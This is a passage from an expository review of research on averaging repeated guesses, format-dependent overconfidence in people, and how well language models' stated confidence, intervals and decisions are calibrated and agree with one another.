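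Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of this gain came from learning, since later guesses were more accurate than earlier ones, and visitors could talk to each other. When van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of learning by averaging each person's guesses in random order, the range fell to about 1.5 to 1.6. That implies a ρ of about two thirds, so people's lasting personal errors accounted for about twice as much variance as random noise.

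Averaging helped more here when a visitor's guesses were further apart in time. Guesses entered together correlated at more than 0.8, while guesses several weeks apart correlated at about 0.5. By the formula, two guesses correlated at 0.8 are worth one guess each from 1.11 people, and two correlated at 0.5 are worth one each from 1.33 people. The gains of 0.11 and 0.33 agree well with Vul and Pashler's tenth and third. Visitors chose when to come back, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, but the pattern was similar in all three years.

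In 2015 the typical guess, measured by the geometric mean, was 86% too high. Averaging guesses from more people doesn't remove this error, which is the b in the formula.

### Making the second guess different

A second guess can be useful even if it is worse than the first. Suppose the truth is 50 and a woman first guesses 45. If her second guess is 60, it is twice as far off, but the average of 52.5 is closer than her first guess. Averaging in any second guess between 45 and 65 would improve on her first. The benefit depends on her errors pointing in different directions, which in the formula means a low ρ.

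In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a way to improve the average of a person's own estimates, called dialectical bootstrapping. People first assume that their estimate is wrong. They then think of reasons why it might be, work out whether these reasons make it too high or too low, and make a new estimate with those reasons in mind. Herzog and Hertwig found that this improved the average more than simply guessing again.

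One of these steps, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, can make averaging less likely to help. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies with 8,465 people, most of whom estimated figures such as the percentage of survey participants who owned an iPad. Some people had to answer the high-or-low question before guessing again. In the first five studies, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess in 47 to 55% of cases without the question and in 46 to 50% with it. The share was lower with the question in all five, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

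Gaertig and Simmons explain the result by comparing two ways of making a second guess. Sally, for example, makes guesses that vary around the true value of 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and her first guess is 62. If she draws a second guess from the same distribution, it will probably be lower, and the average of the two will be closer to the true value than her first guess 64% of the time. If she instead starts from 62 and picks a direction at random, the average will be closer only 44% of the time.

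The question also changed the direction in which people moved. Without it, they usually moved towards the middle of the scale, which was often right because about three quarters of first guesses were too extreme. The question made them more likely to move further out, which helped when the true answer was itself extreme. On items such as the percentage of participants who had tried bungee jumping (5%), the average beat the first guess in 58% of cases with the question and 53% without it.

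These percentages show how often averaging helped but not by how much, so averaging can reduce the squared error even if it helps only half the time. The studies also tested only one step of dialectical bootstrapping, without asking people to think of reasons first, so they don't show that the full method fails. They do show that the benefit of a second guess depends on how people arrive at it.

### What a second guess reveals about belief

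Averaging a person's first guess with another guess from the same person makes it more accurate on average. This could not happen if the first guess made the best possible use of everything the person knew, so one guess leaves out some of what people know. This is the firmest conclusion about belief that the experiments support.

Vul and Pashler inferred something stronger, that people's knowledge takes the form of a probability distribution over possible answers and that each guess is a sample from it. A man unsure about airports might give some weight to 20%, more to 30% and some to 40%, and report whichever value he happens to draw. At least three other accounts fit the main result:

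- He has a single belief, say 30%, and adds random error when he turns it into an answer. This is the measurement-error model from survey research.
- He has no stored number or distribution, only facts about airports, and builds an estimate from whichever facts come to mind.
- He remembers his first answer and deliberately moves away from it, using some knowledge of the direction in which he tends to err.

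A benefit from delay fits all these accounts, because people who remember their first answer may stay close to it, whatever process produced it, and forgetting would free them to give a more independent one. Kathleen Hourihan and Aaron Benjamin found that people with poorer working memory gained more from averaging, which also fits all the accounts. A more direct test would compare the spread of a person's guesses with how unsure the person claims to be. If guesses are samples from a distribution of belief, the spread should increase with the stated uncertainty, whereas errors in reporting need not depend on uncertainty.

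Averaging repeated probability judgments doesn't remove any bias they share, such as the noise model's pull towards 50%, just as averaging survey items doesn't remove their shared bias. The average may therefore differ from both the credence and the truth.

### Repeated answers from one model

Language models make the experiment easier, because a model that answers in a fresh conversation has no memory of its first answer. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) compare a model's repeated answers to Vul and Pashler's inner crowd. They asked ten older models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and sampled 30 answers to each. The median of Llama 3.1 70B's answers was off by 49% of the true number on average, compared with 655% for its single answer at temperature 0. For GPT-4 the figures were 100% and 104%, so the median barely helped, and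 always answering zero would also have given an error of 100%. Means were often much worse than medians because a few extreme answers dominated them.

Forecasting gives a better idea of how much newer models gain from averaging. Researchers score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten separate runs of a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with news searches. The Brier score fell 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs vary independently around the forecaster's own average, averaging ten removes nine tenths of the noise, so more runs could lower the score only to about 0.141. The same figures imply that a typical run lies about 10 percentage points from that average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also reports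 a gain from averaging a system's forecasts, and finds that variations on the simple average add little.

Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. Yuan and colleagues checked sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should sum to 1. Averaging ten runs reduced violations of this rule by 42%. If independent noise had caused all the violations, averaging would have reduced the sum's typical deviation from 1 by about 68%, and the squared deviation by 90%, so some of the incoherence was systematic.

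### Several models

Averaging over different models can also cancel errors peculiar to one of them, as averaging over people cancels personal bias. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models, using 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models.

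The design allowed at most three forecasts per model, so a team from one model could not have won. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the team on the same questions they used to score it, which makes the winner look better than it is. But when they varied the weights of three models without this cap, a mixture again did best.

The errors of different models are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula, averaging any number of models with that correlation would be worth at most 1.3 independent ones. The correlation may overstate how similar the models are, since an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

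Averaging across models also helps less when one of them is clearly better. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models had a Brier score of 0.219, slightly worse than the best single model's 0.217. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, instead used past questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 questions whose answers came after the models' training data ended, the weighted combinations beat every individual model and every simple average.

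Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, let small models discuss a question in groups of three. Discussion improved on averaging the separate answers when the three models were different, but not when they were copies of one model. Yet averaging a single model's repeated answers, without discussion, sometimes beat the mixed group. Gemini's average did so at counting disks in a jar and forecasting World Cup results, and Claude's did so at judging conference papers. The best single model varied by task, so a user who doesn't know which one is best still has a reason to mix them.

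### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in a single reply differs from sampling separate replies because the model writes each number with the earlier ones in its context, so the numbers are not independent. In an example from Jhang, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The list looks more like a description of the uncertainty around one answer than five attempts at the question.

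The effect on accuracy varied. In one test, models judged the probability of an outcome that the prompt had already disclosed. Asking for five estimates increased the error by about 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In later tests, asking for weights raised errors by 2 to 4 points, but the errors were almost the same whether Jhang then used the weights or took a plain average. This is minor evidence from one study, but it gives no reason to expect several numbers in one reply to work like an inner crowd.

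## Why does overconfidence depend on the form of the question?

Researchers can learn how unsure people are by having them guess again, as in the inner-crowd experiments, or by asking them directly. Direct answers depend heavily on the form of the question. The same people can look well calibrated when they judge whether a statement is true and badly overconfident when they give a range for an unknown number. Psychologists call this format dependence.

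### Three questions about one belief

Suppose a student thinks there is a 25% chance that Burma has fewer than 25 million people and a 25% chance that it has more than 60 million. If a researcher asks for the range she is 50% sure contains the population, she should say 25 to 60 million. If the researcher instead asks how likely the population is to fall in that range, she should say 50%. Both answers come from the same belief, so they should show the same confidence.

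In practice they don't. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, summarise the usual pattern, which Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson had documented in 1999:

| Format | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Does Burma have more or fewer than 10 million people? How sure are you, from 50% to 100%? | Almost no bias |
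| Single probability | How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that Burma has more than 10 million people? | Slight overconfidence |
| Interval | Give the smallest range that you are 90% certain contains Burma's population. | Extreme overconfidence |

When people give ranges they are 100% certain of, often only about 40% contain the true value. Ranges that people are 90% sure of contain it about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008).

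Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that overconfidence depends even on how people are asked for an interval. When people gave both ends of an 80% interval at once, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they separately gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, the resulting 80% interval contained the truth 57% of the time.

Soll and Klayman also checked whether random variation in width could explain the misses. If half of a person's 80% intervals were twice as wide as they should be and the other half had almost no width, the average width would be right, but only about 50% of the intervals would contain the true value. This variation contributed, but the main cause was that intervals were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

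Overconfidence can depend on the form of the question even when the interval is the same. In two experiments published in 2004, Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Juslin had people either produce intervals or judge the probability that the same intervals contained the true value. The overconfidence nearly disappeared when people judged the intervals. The researchers used this result to develop a remedy, which adjusts the interval until the person's judged probability matches the level required.

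### Treating a small sample as the whole population

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference with what they call the naive sampling model. It has three steps:

1. The student recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia.
2. She thinks of a few other Asian countries whose populations she knows.
3. She treats these few as if they represented all of Asia.

To judge how likely an interval is to contain the true value, a person counts how many of the countries she recalls have values inside it. If one of four does, she says 25%. To produce a 50% interval, she uses the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of her sample as its endpoints. She is naive only in that she doesn't allow for the size of the sample.

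This does little harm when she judges an interval. If 34% of Asian countries have populations in the given range, each country she recalls has a 34% chance of being in it, so the share in her sample is 34% on average. Her individual answers will be rough, as in models of noisy sampling, but they won't be consistently too high.

Producing an interval is different, as a 100% interval shows most simply. In the model, this runs from the smallest recalled population to the largest. Suppose she recalls three countries. Together with Burma that makes four, and if her three are a random selection, Burma is equally likely to be in any position from smallest to largest. It will therefore be the smallest or the largest half the time, and her "100%" interval will miss it. With n recalled countries,

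share of true values inside = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Four countries give 60%. To get the 40% that experiments often find, people would have to rely on only two or three.

A 50% interval based on four cases also contains too few true values. A small sample usually misses the extremes of the population, so the interval would contain only 39% of true values even if populations followed a bell curve and the middle of the sample matched the middle of the population. The middle of a small sample usually differs from the population's, which lowers the figure to 34% in Hansson and colleagues' simulations.

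One experiment tested the model with 40 students and a list of 188 countries. Half of the students produced 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the countries' populations, 120 each. The other half judged how likely these intervals were to contain the true values, then produced their own. Judging led to much less overconfidence, about 10 percentage points. When the judges produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the first group, so the effect did not come from differences between the people in the two groups.

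The model predicts almost no bias for judged intervals, so the remaining 10 points need another explanation. Hansson and colleagues suggest that judges often recalled the same countries as the people who had produced the intervals. A judge who thinks of exactly the same four countries will find the interval as convincing as its author did. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record which countries people recalled.

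Knowing more about a subject doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence in interval estimates. McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals about both the university and the technology industry. Each group's intervals on its own subject were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the truth no more often.

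This fits the formula above, in which the share of hits depends only on how many cases a person recalls. An expert can recall cases that are more relevant, which makes the interval narrower and better centred, but the share of hits stays the same if the expert recalls no more cases than a novice. In 2007 Juslin, Winman and Hansson published a fuller version of the model, which ties the number of cases to short-term memory. In experiments in 2008, they found that even long practice hardly reduced overconfidence in intervals, and that people with a larger short-term memory were less overconfident.

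### The case for narrow intervals

Another explanation is that people prefer a useful answer to a safe one. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed in the 1990s that people care about informativeness as well as accuracy, both when they give intervals and when they evaluate them. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second is correct, but many people would still think the first was better.

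This could also explain why people do better when they judge an interval they are given. A narrower range is more informative to the listener, but once the range is fixed, saying "90%" is no more informative than saying "60%". It may also explain why, in some studies, people's 99% intervals are hardly wider than their 75% intervals. Hansson and colleagues' participants did give wider intervals at higher confidence levels, but they answered at all three levels and may have noticed that their answers should differ.

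If people narrow their intervals to be helpful, they should not fully believe in them. In one experiment, people who had given ten 90% intervals guessed on average that only six contained the truth. *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence* reports that asking for such counts and paying for accuracy reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. Much of the apparent overconfidence in intervals therefore depends on the response format. The result fits both the informativeness account and the naive sampling model, which predicts that people who recall new cases when reviewing their intervals will become less sure of them.

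The two explanations are compatible, since people could start with too narrow a range and shorten it further to be helpful. But even if a narrow range is useful in conversation, planners can't safely assume it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. McKenzie and colleagues describe an American manufacturer that used its marketing staff's range of likely sales to decide the size of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.

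### Confidence in each answer and the number correct

People's confidence in individual answers also conflicts with their estimates of how many they got right. In a 1991 study, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting gave people 50 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. Their confidence in each answer averaged about 67%, but they got only about 53% right. Yet they estimated that they had got about half of the 50 right, which was slightly too low.

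These estimates are inconsistent. The expected number of correct answers is the sum of the confidence in each answer, even if the errors are related. Someone who is 67% sure of each of 50 answers should therefore expect to get 33 or 34 right, not 25.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people think of different things when they rate their confidence in one answer and when they estimate how many answers they got right. Someone deciding which of two German cities is larger might recall that only one has a football team in the top league, and base her confidence on how often that clue is right. To estimate her score, she thinks about how she usually does in quizzes. They also argued that researchers make people look overconfident by choosing questions on which usually reliable clues mislead. When they paired large German cities at random, people were right 72% of the time and 71% confident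 on average.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in 1996 that selecting questions at random doesn't always remove overconfidence. When Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people which of two randomly chosen American states had the higher high-school graduation rate, they were about 66% confident in their answers but right only half the time. Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that they had long distinguished between judging a single case and judging a set of cases. For example, a manager can be sure that a project will finish on time while knowing that most projects finish late.

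The reply makes a convincing case against the idea that overconfidence comes only from trick questions, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between people's counts and their confidence. A researcher who wants to know how confident someone is in 50 answers still gets one result by averaging the person's confidence in each answer and another by asking how many they think they got right.

### Hard and easy questions

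Difficulty matters as well as format. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which became known as the hard-easy effect. Its simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. If

confidence = a + b × accuracy

with b less than 1, then

overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

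Suppose people's confidence equals a + b × accuracy, where a is 0.35 and b is 0.5. On a hard test, where they get 50% right, their confidence is 60%. On an easy one, where they get 90% right, it is 80%. They are overconfident by 10 points on the hard test and underconfident by 10 on the easy one, even though neither vanity nor false modesty is involved.

Random error in judging difficulty can produce this pattern through regression to the mean. People who cannot tell exactly how hard a test is will rate very hard tests as easier than they are and very easy tests as harder. Some of the effect may also come from how researchers classify questions. If they call questions hard because people got them wrong, bad luck alone will make confidence exceed accuracy on the "hard" questions.

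*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the difficulty of a question doesn't depend on how well models answer it.

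The eleven models tested showed a clear hard-easy effect. For a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The table compares "reasoning" models, which their makers market as working through a problem before they answer, with the other models.

| Type of model | Actual probability | Stated confidence | Hard-easy slope |
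|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.73 |

The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on whether the margin was 1 year or 20. Noise is a poor explanation, because even a model with a noisy estimate of difficulty should be less confident on average when the margin is 1 year. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of only 0.05.

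LifeEval also resembles judging an interval, since the researchers set the interval's width and the model supplies only the centre and the probability. The reasoning models were almost unbiased at this, as people are. But the models may have seen the life tables in training, so their good calibration may not carry over to less familiar subjects.

Across the study's six question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. This 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

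People and models can also differ in overconfidence on the same questions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. People were right 66% of the time and 70% confident, which fits the small bias usual for two-choice questions. Five models, including GPT-4o and o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

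The models' confidence still helped predict their accuracy. For each 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, compared with about 5 for people. These models' confidence stayed within a narrow band near the top of the scale, even when their accuracy varied widely. Users could correct for this if they knew about it, but they would be badly misled if they took "90%" literally.

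### Intervals from language models

Models, like people, give intervals that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) with FermiEval, a set of questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On average, the 99% intervals of several small commercial models contained the right answer only 65% of the time. That share stayed about the same as the requested confidence rose from 90% to 99.8%.

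To explain this, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees only a slice of its own distribution of possible answers each time, and treats the slice as the whole. Suppose the distribution is well calibrated and the slice contains a share β of it. Then

share of true values inside = requested confidence × β

If β is 0.65, a 90% interval contains the truth about 59% of the time and a 99% interval about 64%. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, which fits the prediction reasonably well. The theory resembles naive sampling because in both, the respondent mistakes part of the distribution for all of it.

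If the theory is right, a model's repeated answers can be combined into a correct 90% interval by taking the 5th percentile of their lower ends and the 95th percentile of their upper ends. This doesn't require knowing β. When β is 0.65, for example, the lower ends of the model's 90% intervals are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of these lower ends is at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, or the 5th percentile of the full distribution, which is where the lower end belongs. Averaging the lower ends would instead put it near the 21st percentile, which is far too high.

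Larger models are also overconfident when they give intervals. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, but more reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

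Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. They took some questions with known answers, worked out how much wider the intervals had to be to contain 95% of those answers, and widened the remaining intervals by the same factor. This brought most groups of intervals close to 95%. The correction needs known answers to similar questions, and it does not measure the model's own uncertainty.

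Models forecast better when they had access to news articles. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the outcome most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. All the models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, so the widths gave some indication of how uncertain the estimates were.

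The requested confidence level made only a modest difference here too. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 for an interval without naming a level, 68% of its intervals contained the outcome, compared with 75% when the prompt specified 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67% and 74%. The models may have learned from human writing how wide ranges usually are, and then adjusted too little for an unusual request.

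### Comparing formats in one model

These studies use different models and questions, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the format. Epstein and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked GPT-4o mini for intervals, and also built intervals from the probabilities it gave to each possible power of ten as its next token. At the 90% level, the constructed intervals contained the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the stated intervals. So on the same questions, the model's token probabilities showed more uncertainty than its stated intervals. But the constructed intervals contained the answer more often partly because they were wider. On a score that penalises both width and misses, they did worse than the stated intervals at the 90% level and better at 95% and 99%.

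The order of the questions can matter too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were less overconfident, and more sensitive to difficulty, when they were prompted only for their confidence and prompted separately for the answer. This may be because a model that hasn't yet written an answer can't be influenced by it, but the model may also be rating the difficulty of the question instead of the quality of its own reply.

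*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of people and chatbots on estimating how many answers they will get right. In its first study, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people predicted American football games, rated their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%, and then estimated how many they would get right. People estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%. ChatGPT's estimate was 67.1% and its score was 66.4%, while Bard's estimate was 65.7% and its score was only 56.7%. Each chatbot did the task just once a week for nine or ten weeks, so the difference between them may be partly luck.

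In other tasks, Cash and colleagues asked for estimates both before and after each task. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people who had overestimated their performance typically lowered their estimates afterwards, but the chatbots did not. A model's count may therefore be a general expectation about such tasks that depends little on the answers it has just given.

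The format can determine whether a model reports any confidence. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), six models assessed child-welfare cases and then rated their confidence as a percentage and as a category. In 331 of 1,260 responses, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a category. The reverse happened only four times. The two questions also differed in wording, so asking for a number may not be the cause. Still, a study that used only percentages would have had no confidence rating for about a quarter of the responses.

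No published study seems to have asked the same model for intervals, probabilities and counts on the same questions. The most useful part of such a test would be having the model produce 90% intervals and then judge them in fresh conversations. The test would also need to control for who appears to have written each interval, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares answers presented as the model's own with the same answers presented as the user's.

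The competing explanations predict different levels of judged confidence. Suppose the intervals contain the truth 59% of the time. If models behave like naive samplers and draw new cases for each question, their judged confidence should average about 59%. If they draw on a new 65% slice of their distribution each time, it should average about 77%. And if putting a claim in the prompt is enough to raise a model's confidence in it, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin found with trivia answers, the average could be higher still.

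## Can one degree of belief predict a model's answers to many prompts?

A model's confidence depends on how a researcher asks for it, so no single answer reliably shows what the model believes. Survey researchers had the same problem with attitudes, so they inferred an unobserved attitude from many imperfect answers. Smolin and Wilder do the same for language models. They ask a model about one uncertain matter in 16 different ways and test whether a single number between 0 and 1, a latent belief, can predict the answers.

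### Sixteen prompts about each case

The study covers three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model receives a short profile of an American from a national health survey and assesses whether the person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it receives part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to find the werewolves among them, and assesses whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, the cases are social science experiments, and the model assesses whether the average answer was higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

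Three of the prompts ask how likely the event is. The model answers with a number, with one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing one of five probability ranges. The other 13 prompts ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of them leaves the standard to the model, and the other 12 set it in three different ways:

| Act if the probability is at least | Points won on a bet that risks 1 point | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
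|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

The three decisions in each row are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result. With a credence of p, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 gains rp − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). For r = 4, that threshold is 20%. The same calculation applies when a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm.

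Suppose a model recommends screening a patient at thresholds of 5% and 10%, but not at 20% or 33.3%. Its belief seems to lie between 10% and 20%, so an observer would expect it to accept the bet that wins 9 points and decline the one that wins 4.

### The statistical model

Real answers are less tidy than this, so Smolin and Wilder allow for noise. They call the latent belief z and assume that the stated probability varies around z and equals it on average. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation amounts to

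odds of a yes = (odds of z / odds of t)^b

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The threshold t is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b measures how sharply the chance of a yes changes around that point. If t is 20% and b is 2, the chance of a yes is 16% when z is 10%, 50% when z is 20%, and 88% when z is 40%. With a much larger b, the model would almost always say yes when z is above t and no when z is below it.

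Smolin and Wilder estimate t and b for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

Without further restrictions, any set of answers would pass the test, because a single number can encode it. The digits of 0.1011, for example, could stand for yes, no, yes, yes, but such a number would not resemble a belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore require b to be positive, so that a higher z makes a yes more likely for every prompt. They also assume that the answers are independent once z is fixed, so z must account for any correlation between them.

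In the equation, t can differ from the threshold stated in the prompt. If a model behaved as though every 10% threshold were 40%, the estimate of t would be 40% and the predictions could still be excellent. The equation can therefore predict answers well even when framing effects are large, just as two variables can be highly correlated when one is uniformly shifted.

### How well the latent belief predicts answers

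The main test was to predict the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and vice versa. It covered nine models, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The concordance index measures how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases that received different answers, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

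These scores depend partly on how much the cases differ. A model that treats old age and diabetes as risk factors will tend to give higher answers for an elderly diabetic than for a healthy young adult under every prompt. The result shows that capable models rank cases in much the same way however the question is put, but their belief about any one patient could still change with the prompt.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted one rule to two of the three framings, such as bets and error costs, and used it to predict decisions in the third. This rule did take the threshold from the prompt, so a large framing effect would have made the predictions inaccurate. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80% of the variance, even when the third framing came from a new domain. The predictions were considerably less accurate for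 weaker models.

Of the three models whose estimated thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra's were the closest to the instructed ones and hardly depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another framing. Risk aversion might justify this, but it means a model can call an event 60% likely and still refuse a bet at 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has degrees of belief but doesn't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

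The stated probability was a good measure of the latent belief. In the best models, it alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This share is based on improvement over guessing, which gives a concordance of 0.5. If the other answers together give a concordance of 0.92 and the stated probability gives 0.88, the share is 0.38/0.42, or about 90%. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

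The comparison may make some of the weaker models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts. This left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

### The branching experiment

Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so two replies to the same prompt can differ because different points happened to come up. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. For each case,

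share due to reasoning = variance between pieces / (variance between pieces + variance within pieces)

The share was typically about 0.5. If a model's stated probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points overall, those stated after the same piece of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

In a second version, the models answered all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same piece of reasoning. Answers that followed different pieces usually still predicted one another to some extent.

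This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, with the reasons a model happens to write down serving as the considerations. It is weaker evidence that the model's belief changed as it reasoned, because the reasoning may end with a conclusion such as "fairly unlikely" that later answers simply restate. In either case, an average over many runs shows what a model typically concludes, but predicting its next decision in a particular conversation may require the text of that conversation. Whether the model's belief is its typical conclusion or the one it reaches in a particular conversation depends on whether beliefs belong to the weights or to an instance.

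### When decisions contradict stated confidence

Other researchers have found models acting against their stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events. They then gave the models $100 to bet on each event at odds from Metaculus. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on it if the odds imply 45%. No model bet on the side its stated probability favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Nearly all the models had bet on the correct side in a warm-up with a fair coin, so most of them could do the task.

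The betting prompt contained the market's probability, which the original question did not. A model could reasonably treat this as evidence, but moving towards the market doesn't justify changing sides, since an estimate that moves from 60% towards the market's 45% is still above 45%. Random noise could cause some reversals, but not in most cases. The prompt itself may be partly responsible, because the published example contains a single worked bet, on "yes". A model that imitated it would bet on "yes" too often, whatever its own estimate. This would fit the finding that each model's choices of side correlated at about 0.9 between two versions of the instructions.

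Pal and colleagues found that models' confidence matched their behavior better in other tasks. When a user told GPT-4o that its answer was wrong, it stood by the answer more often when it was more confident (rank correlation 0.84). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.44. Models that could look up the answer to a trivia question generally did so more often when they were less confident, but for some models the relationship was close to zero.

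A sharper conflict involves DeepSeek V3.2, which Smolin and Wilder also tested. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Under these rules, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100 points. With penalties of 10 points or more, DeepSeek V3.2's average stated confidence was 85%, and its choice to answer or decline matched the choice implied by its confidence only 18% of the time. Its stated confidence was still informative, because when the researchers used it to decide which questions the model should answer, the average score, scaled for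 the size of the penalty, rose from −0.80 to −0.12.

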